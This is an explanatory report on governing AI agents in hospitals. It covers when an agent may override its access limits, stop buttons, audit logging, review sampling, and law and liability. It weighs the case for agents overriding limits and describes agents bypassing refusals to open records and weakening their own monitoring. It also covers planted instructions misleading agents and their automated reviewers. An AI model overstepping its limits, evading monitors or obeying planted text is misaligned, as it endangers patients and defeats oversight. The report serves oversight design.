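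There is still a serious argument for letting agents override their own limits. Hospitals gave doctors overrides because no list of permissions covers every emergency, and the same is true for agents. An agent may also have read more of the patient's chart than anyone on the night shift. If models keep improving, some may eventually judge an emergency better than an exhausted doctor.

However, a later review can't prevent the harm, and Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent does not fear an audit. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. The agent's stated reason would not help the reviewer much either, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

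A supporter of overrides could suggest stricter conditions, such as one override per patient, a nightly limit and an immediate alert to the doctor. These would reduce the damage considerably, but each added condition brings the hospital closer to setting the agent's emergency powers in advance.

### A threshold for overriding

A simple model helps to show when an override is worth the risk. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real and that the override would help. Let *W* be the harm of a wrong override and *D* the harm of delay when the override was needed. The expected harm of overriding is (1 − *p*)*W*, and the expected harm of waiting is *pD*. The agent should override only if waiting would do more harm, which means:

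*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 10 and *D* is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. If a human can answer within minutes and *D* falls to 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. An agent whose estimate falls between 9% and 67% should therefore act in the first case and wait in the second. Hospitals can remove much of the case for letting agents override their limits by getting humans to answer faster.

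The model assumes that a justified override does no harm and that a hospital can compare a breach of privacy with an injury on a single scale. No hospital can make that comparison precisely, so the numbers are only illustrative.

False claims of emergency lower *p*. If 20 of 100 claims are real, *p* is 20%, well above the 9% threshold. If people then learn that the word "emergency" opens records and make 300 more false claims, only 20 of 400 are real, and *p* falls to 5%. The agent should then refuse every claim, including those for the 20 patients who need help.

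False claims influence some models. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, citing an emergency protocol led the models to open unnecessary identifiers more often than a plain request did, though less often than a false claim of approval. Under the strictest written policy, all the unnecessary accesses that didn't show in the answer came from kinds of pressure other than citing an emergency protocol. A hospital can also require evidence the person making the claim can't create, such as an ambulance record or a reading from a heart monitor.

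### Why reading and ordering need different answers

A wrong order can kill, so *W* is much higher for ordering than for reading one line of a record. With illustrative values, the thresholds look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong (*W*) | Harm of delay (*D*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one restricted entry, nobody available | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Read one restricted entry, doctor nearby | 10 | 5 | 67% |
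| Send a drug order, nobody available | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Send a drug order, doctor nearby | 100 | 5 | 95% |

An order also has more ways to be wrong, because the agent must both recognise the emergency and choose the right drug. If it has an 80% chance of being right about the emergency and a separate 60% chance of being right about the drug, *p* is 48%.

Reading an entry in a patient's record can also do lasting harm, but the hospital can limit the disclosure by showing only a drug's name and dose, and only to a doctor who could have opened the entry anyway. It has no similar way to limit the harm from a wrong antidote once a nurse has injected it.

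The medication agent can read a record with nobody else present, but it can't give an injection. A nurse who is at the bedside to give the drug can usually also phone a doctor, so the agent would rarely need to send a drug order alone.

### The four designs at 3:10 a.m.

For the unconscious patient with the head wound, the designs would work out as follows:

| | Restricted medication entry | Antidote |
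|---|---|---|
| Only a clinician may override | The agent reports the hidden entry and the doctor opens it | The doctor decides and orders |
| Short extension | The doctor approves, and the agent reads that entry for five minutes | The doctor signs or rejects a draft |
| Narrow emergency powers | If nobody answers within two minutes, the agent shows the drug, dose and date | The agent may order a clotting test but not the antidote |
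| The agent overrides alone | The agent opens the notes and someone reviews this later | The agent may send an order based on the wrong list |

The emergency is clearly real, but the hidden entry may not matter. It could be a sleeping pill from years ago. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the drug would change the treatment. That is high enough for the agent to read the entry when nobody is available, where the threshold is 9%, but not when a doctor is nearby, where it is 67%. The doctor is in the room, so the agent should ask.

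A short extension could protect the patient's privacy better than the doctor's own override, because the agent can fetch one line, whereas the doctor might have to look through therapy notes to find it. The approval should count as a break-glass override in the doctor's name, because the notes are closed to the doctor too.

If the doctor and everyone else on the contact list are busy with a second patient, narrow emergency powers would be more useful than handing over to a human, but they would work only if someone had recorded that the first patient is unconscious. An agent that could override its limits on its own would not need that record, but it might open the patient's entire psychiatric history to find one drug.

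The decision about the antidote is much easier. The two lists name different blood thinners, so the agent may have little better than an even chance of choosing the right antidote, and the doctor is nearby. The agent should show the doctor the conflict and leave the order to them. On present evidence, a hospital could reasonably let agents request short extensions of read access, and perhaps give them a few fixed powers to read records and order simple tests, while leaving every emergency drug order to a clinician.

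### Stopping an agent

Staff also need to be able to stop the agent. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. An amendment has postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends testing before purchase whether a patient or clinician can keep the agent's output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it.

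The threshold model also applies to stopping an agent. If a needless stop does a harm of 1 and leaving a faulty agent running does a harm of 20, staff should stop it when the chance of a fault exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A nurse with a reasonable suspicion should therefore be able to pause the agent for one patient without asking a manager. Switching it off for the whole hospital does more harm, because other wards lose it too, so that decision should probably rest with someone who can see the wider effects. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want the pharmacists who oversee such systems to have the authority to restrict or halt a function, and argue that hospitals can't hold them responsible without it.

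The stop button should cut off the agent's access tokens and tools without relying on the agent's cooperation, especially since some agents elsewhere have weakened their own monitoring. This may not work instantly. Parkinson and colleagues point out that systems may have stored a copy of a token and that requests already sent will still complete. Staff should therefore check what the agent did in the minutes around the stop.

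### Undoing its drafts and working without it

The hospital can withdraw all of a faulty agent's unsigned drafts at once if each one shows which agent and version wrote it. Where a doctor has already signed a draft, a clinician should review the order and decide whether to cancel it, because automatically cancelling a heart drug, for example, could be as dangerous as the original mistake. Staff may also have copied the agent's text into notes and referral letters, which the hospital would have to find and correct separately.

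The hospital should delete the agent's working memory before restarting it, because a planted instruction that caused the trouble might otherwise still be there. Parkinson and colleagues treat what an agent has read as still present after its access expires, and they end a session only when the software discards the session's contents.

Ward staff then have to do the work themselves. They need a list of the tasks the agent had not finished, because a half-completed medication check could look complete. Enough of them also need to know how to do the check by hand, which a hospital could test by switching the agent off for a planned shift every few months. If the medication agent stopped at 3:12 a.m., the doctor would still have both lists and a telephone, but would mainly need to know that nobody had yet worked out which blood thinner the patient takes.

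## How should an agent's action be logged and reviewed, and who answers for it?

After staff stop a faulty agent, someone has to find out what it did and whether it made the same mistake with other patients. A clinician's log entry shows who opened what and when, and a reviewer can ask the clinician about the rest. Asking an agent is much less useful, so its log has to contain more than a clinician's.

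### What the log needs to contain

A reviewer needs to know which version of which agent acted, whom it acted for, what its task was, what data it read, which tools it called, whether the access policy allowed each call, and who approved the result.

An agent's version matters because a developer can change its model without changing its name. A version number helps only if someone remembers to update it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model. The system would check that identity at every critical operation, so an altered agent could not pass as the old one. If the agent runs on an outside company's servers, the hospital would depend on that company to supply the signature.

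The log must also show the agent's own identity, not only the doctor's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for logging in, compares letting an agent use a person's login to giving someone else your password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists health information sharing as an area where it is essential to be able to prove who did what.

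The log should include the agent's refused requests as well as its successful ones. Otherwise, an agent that tried forty times to open a restricted note would look the same as one that never tried. The EHR and the program that checks the agent's tool calls should write these entries, and the agent should have no way to change them.

Official guidance on logging AI agents' actions and linking them to people is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions. The draft suggested uses in office work,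 security and software development, but not in health care.

### Two kinds of FHIR record

FHIR already has two record types that can hold most of this information. An AuditEvent records that something happened in a system, including a read or a refused request. A Provenance record describes how a particular piece of data came about. If the medication agent reads two lists, the EHR should write AuditEvents, but no Provenance record is needed until the agent creates or changes something.

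| What the reviewer needs | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | `agent.who`, which points to a description of the software | `agent.who`, likewise |
| Person it acted for | A second `agent`, marked as the requestor | `agent.onBehalfOf` |
| Task | `purposeOfEvent`, plus the task as an `entity` | The clinician's request, as an `entity` |
| Data read | `entity` | `entity`, for data behind the result |
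| Tool calls | One AuditEvent for each call | Only calls that created or changed data |
| Policy decision | `outcome` and `agent.policy` | `policy` |
| Approver | A separate AuditEvent for the signature | An `agent` with the role of verifier |

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for trial use, adds a label called AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). Software that follows the guide must put the label on every record that AI has produced or altered, even if the AI changed only one field. The label does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the record. Those details go in a Provenance record, which the guide leaves optional, so a missing Provenance record does not mean no AI was involved. A hospital that wants to review its agents' orders should require a Provenance record for each one.

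At least one developer has done this on a small scale. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a product in use at two German practices with about ten doctors. The product turns speech into text, replaces identifying details and has a language model suggest entries for the record. When a doctor approves an entry, the software saves it with its Provenance. This shows that the method can work in routine care, but a large hospital's agents would produce far more records.

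### The entry for the unconscious patient

Suppose the medication agent finds the conflict between the two lists and tells the doctor. The doctor opens the restricted entry, phones the pharmacy to confirm its list, and asks the agent to draft an order for the antidote. The log, with invented details, would look like this:

| Time | Who acted | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:11:04 | Agent, for the doctor | Read both medication lists | Allowed |
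| 3:11:06 | Agent, for the doctor | Requested the restricted medication entry | Refused |
| 3:11:09 | Agent, for the doctor | Showed the doctor the conflict and the refusal | Allowed |
| 3:14:20 | Doctor | Opened the restricted entry, giving a reason | Break-glass override |
| 3:18:02 | Agent, for the doctor | Saved a draft order for the antidote | Allowed, as a draft |
| 3:18:40 | Doctor | Lowered the dose and signed | Allowed |

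In simplified form, the AuditEvent for the refusal would contain:

```
AuditEvent
  recorded         03:11:06
  action           R (read)
  outcome          4 (did not succeed)
  outcomeDesc      Restricted entry, agent has no override
  purposeOfEvent   ETREAT (emergency treatment)
  agent            Device/medication-agent, version 4.2
    requestor      false
    policy         medication-agent-limits-7
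  agent            Practitioner/duty-doctor
    requestor      true
  source           Hospital EHR
  entity           Patient/7731
  entity           Task/medication-check-5521
  entity           Restricted entry 3
```

The Provenance record for the signed order would contain:

```
Provenance
  target           MedicationRequest/9102, version 2
  recorded         03:18:40
  policy           medication-agent-limits-7
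  reason           AIAST
  agent            author: Device/medication-agent, version 4.2
    onBehalfOf     Practitioner/duty-doctor
  agent            verifier: Practitioner/duty-doctor
  entity           Pharmacy's medication list
  entity           The doctor's request to the agent
```

The target is version 2 because the doctor changed the dose. The EHR should also keep version 1, since a reviewer who sees only the signed order could not tell who chose the dose. The 38 seconds between draft and signature are useful to a reviewer too, though a doctor who already knows the right dose may not need longer.

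The agent's log itself contains sensitive information. Anyone who reads the AuditEvent learns that the patient has a restricted entry, and HL7 warns that stored prompts may include patient data. The hospital therefore has to limit access to the log, much as it limits access to the patient's record.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent normally remembers nothing a week later. If a reviewer gives it the log and asks why it requested the restricted entry, it can write a reason that fits whatever the log contains.

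An explanation the agent writes at the time is somewhat better, but it comes from the same model that chose the action. If a planted instruction misled the model, that instruction may also have shaped the explanation. The model may also leave things out, as the models Lee and colleagues tested often did.

A hospital can test an agent's explanation by changing the facts it cites. Suppose an agent explains that it proposed a low dose because of a poor kidney test result. The hospital could run the same version of the agent several times on a copy of the record in which the result is normal. If the dose stays low each time, the kidney test was probably not the reason. The test requires the original inputs and access to that version of the agent, which the developer may have retired.

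### Which actions people should check

Agents can produce far more entries than people can read, so a hospital has to decide which ones deserve a person's time. It should have someone check every action that could do serious harm or that suggests the agent was straining at its limits. These include:

- orders that took effect without a clinician's signature
- drafts for high-risk drugs such as insulin and blood thinners
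- temporary extensions of access
- repeated attempts after a refusal
- access to a patient outside the task

Software can then pick a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a hospital's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and 1% of them meet one of these conditions. At five minutes each, those 100 tasks would take a little over eight hours to check, and a random sample of 50 others would take about four more. Two reviewers could do this in a day. If 10% of tasks met one of the conditions, the hospital would need more than ten reviewers a day, and narrowing what the agents do would probably be better.

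Reviewers should not let clinicians choose the sample, because people tend to report the errors they noticed, and dangerous errors often go unnoticed.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share *p* of an agent's tasks contain a fault, and a reviewer checks *n* tasks at random and recognises every fault, then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* tasks are free of faults. For a few values, the formula gives:

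| True fault rate | 50 checked | 100 checked | 250 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 92% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

Small samples therefore reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. At 10,000 tasks a day, a fault in one task out of 1,000 would still happen ten times a day.

A hospital can use the same formula to estimate how high the fault rate could be when reviewers find no faults. Suppose they find none in 250 tasks, the number of patients or requests that doctors check at the start of two of Utah's trials. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 1.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, reviewers would find no faults in 250 tasks less than 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives about the same result. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, reviewers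 would need about 3,000 cases without a fault.

The result applies to the whole mix of cases, not to each kind. If only ten of the 250 tasks involved a particular drug and none of the ten had a fault, we could conclude only that the fault rate for that drug is probably below about 26%.

Reviewers also miss faults. If they recognise only a share *s* of them, *sp* replaces *p* in the formula. Doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues recognised about one third at best. At that share, finding no faults in 250 cases shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3.6%.

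The cases must be reasonably independent as well. An agent that misreads the medication list from one ward's old software may misread all of that ward's lists. If reviewers check *m* cases from each ward, and *ρ* measures how alike the cases within a ward are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten cases from each of 25 wards and *ρ* at 0.2, the 250 cases provide only as much information as about 89 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.2% to about 3.4%.

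A model update can completely invalidate the result, because the clean cases came from the previous version. Testing the new version on old cases before it goes live would catch many problems, but the hospital should also check more real tasks for a while. A change in patients can also invalidate the result. An agent that works well for people awaiting a planned hip operation, whose medication lists are usually up to date, may do much worse with unconscious patients at night. New laboratory codes, a different drug list or an extra tool could also change the fault rate, even if the model stays the same.

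### Automated reviewers

A second model can review every log entry, which people can't. But the hospital has to know how often that model is wrong, and it can find out only if people also check some of the entries the model cleared.

Suppose an automated reviewer reads 10,000 tasks, flags 300 and clears 9,700. People check all 300 flagged tasks and find 60 real faults. They also check 300 of the cleared tasks at random and find none. By the shortcut above, up to 1% of the cleared tasks, or 97, could be faulty. The automated reviewer may therefore have caught all the faults or as few as 60 of 157, about 38%. To show that it probably catches at least 90%, people would have to check more than 3,000 of the cleared tasks.

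A cheaper method is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 95 out of 100, the hospital has a fairly precise estimate of the detection rate, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones. Using both methods would make sense, as would taking the planted faults from real incidents where possible.

The hospital has to repeat the measurement after any change to the reviewer, even to its instructions. Changing the instructions made a large difference in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes. The reviewer should preferably use a different model from the agent, so that they share fewer mistakes.

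Planted text can mislead an automated reviewer too. If the referral letter that misled the agent also contains an instruction to mark the case as safe, a reviewer that reads the letter may follow that instruction. The hospital could first have ordinary software check the facts that need no interpretation, such as whether the patient in the order is the patient in the task.

### What the law requires

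US rules are unlikely to change soon. In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule that would require a yearly compliance audit and a written inventory of technology, which could help hospitals find unapproved agents. HHS has since moved the planned date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and classed the work as a long-term action, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) stresses that such dates are estimates and that the existing rule still applies. Hospitals must continue to record and examine activity, but no federal rule lists what an agent's log entry must contain.

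Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, these people must be able to disregard the system's output and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Six months is short for a hospital, since a patient may not discover a harmful prescription until years later. ASTM's specification for health record logs recommends keeping them for at least ten years.

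The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that recommends drugs would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, while one that only reschedules appointments would probably not be high-risk.

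The EU has also passed a law on health records, the European Health Data Space, which requires EHR systems to include a standard logging component (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*). Under *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), patients will be able to see who accessed their data, when, and which data, for at least three years after each access. The required log fields identify the health care provider and the individual who accessed the data, but they include no separate field for software. A system could apparently comply by recording an agent's access under the doctor's name.

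The regulation has its own break-glass override. Patients may restrict access to their data, but a provider can still get access when someone's vital interests require it, and the system must log this in a form the patient can easily find and understand. Providers are not allowed to see that a restriction exists. If the unconscious patient had personally restricted the medication entry, an agent that reported a hidden entry would reveal the restriction. But without the report, the doctor might not think to ask for emergency access.

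Most of this does not apply yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) gives March 2027 as the general start date, with further parts starting in 2029, 2031 and 2035. The rules on patients' access and logging start in 2029 for prescriptions and patient summaries, and in 2031 for test results, images and discharge reports.

### What official guidance adds

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists versions for single agents and groups of agents as planned, but the only outline NIST has released covers predictive AI, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of infection. US agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 required the change.

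The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which recommends a separate identity for each agent, is closer to hospital work. According to the American Hospital Association, it also covers data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data an AI system relies on, and model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time. Drift is another reason to keep sampling after a good result. The council has also published a glossary, because inconsistent terms cause trouble in contracts, regulatory filings and patient safety oversight. For example, a hospital and a developer that define "incident" differently may disagree about whether the developer had to report one. Both documents are guidance, so hospitals are not legally required to follow them.

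### What replaces discipline

HIPAA requires hospitals to punish staff who break the hospital's privacy policies, but its definition of the workforce covers only people. Punishing an agent would achieve little, so the hospital can instead narrow the agent's access, withdraw one of its tools or shut down the faulty version. The hospital can also discipline an employee who used the agent to snoop. If a manager gave the agent more access than its job required, the hospital should ask why.

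The hospital then has to find everyone else the fault affected. If the agent misread one kind of medication list, reviewers can search the Provenance records for every order in which the same version of the agent used that kind of list. A clinician should correct the affected records but keep the original text, so that others can see what earlier decisions relied on. Other hospitals and pharmacies that received the wrong information need the correction too.

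NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two other US agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. They include collecting evidence, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that use them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. In a hospital, the definitions would work out roughly like this:

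| What the agent did | Under NIST's definitions |
|---|---|
| Got around a refusal and opened another patient's record | Control incident |
| Tried to, but the EHR blocked every attempt | Probably a near-miss |
| Opened the record because a planted instruction told it to | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker instructed it |
| Misread a list and drafted the wrong antidote | Probably neither, because it stayed within its limits |

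A hospital needs to treat agents' clinical errors as patient-safety incidents, whether or not the agent broke a rule. If it reported only rule violations, it would miss errors such as giving the wrong antidote, which could do patients the most harm.

HIPAA requires the hospital to notify patients of a privacy breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The rule exempts cases where staff, or others acting under the hospital's authority, open a record unintentionally and in good faith. It is unclear whether software can act in good faith, so a cautious hospital would not rely on this exception. A wrong draft that a doctor caught is not a privacy breach, but the hospital should tell a patient who received the wrong drug, whatever the privacy rules require. If the agent counts as a medical device and may have contributed to a death, the hospital must also report the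 death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

### The clinician, the hospital and the developer

An agent cannot pay damages, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations around it. NIST has found that even the practical division of work among them is unclear. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

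The clinician's legal position is the most settled. A doctor who signs an agent's draft order makes it their own, and US malpractice law generally asks whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. The agent's advice does not excuse the doctor from checking, but it is less clear how much checking a court would expect. A doctor who signs 200 drafts a shift cannot reread each patient's record. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that human approval is supposed to provide.

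Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and in many US states also for their own failure to choose and oversee staff and equipment with care. They might therefore be liable if they gave an agent too much access, ignored a known fault or left doctors no time to review its drafts. Hospitals remain responsible under HIPAA for protecting their patient records. A developer that handles those records as a hospital's contractor also has direct duties under HIPAA's Security Rule.

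In the United States, the developer's liability for injuries is the least settled. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can have to pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The developer may argue that the doctor had the final say, or that the hospital changed the agent's instructions. Its contract may also require the hospital to cover its losses, but that normally does not stop a patient from suing the developer.

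The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this question by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep good logs. The patient still has to show that the agent, not the doctor's own judgement, caused the injury, although the court can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex.

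In the night-shift case, responsibility would depend largely on what the log recorded. If the agent displayed both medication lists and the doctor signed an order for the wrong antidote without looking at them, the doctor would probably bear most of the responsibility. If the hospital had set up the screen so that it hid the pharmacy's list, the hospital would bear more of it. If a software fault dropped the list before it reached the screen, that would suggest the developer was responsible. If the hospital let the agent send the order without a doctor's signature, there would be no clinician's decision to judge, and a court would have to divide responsibility between the hospital and the developer with few earlier cases to guide it.
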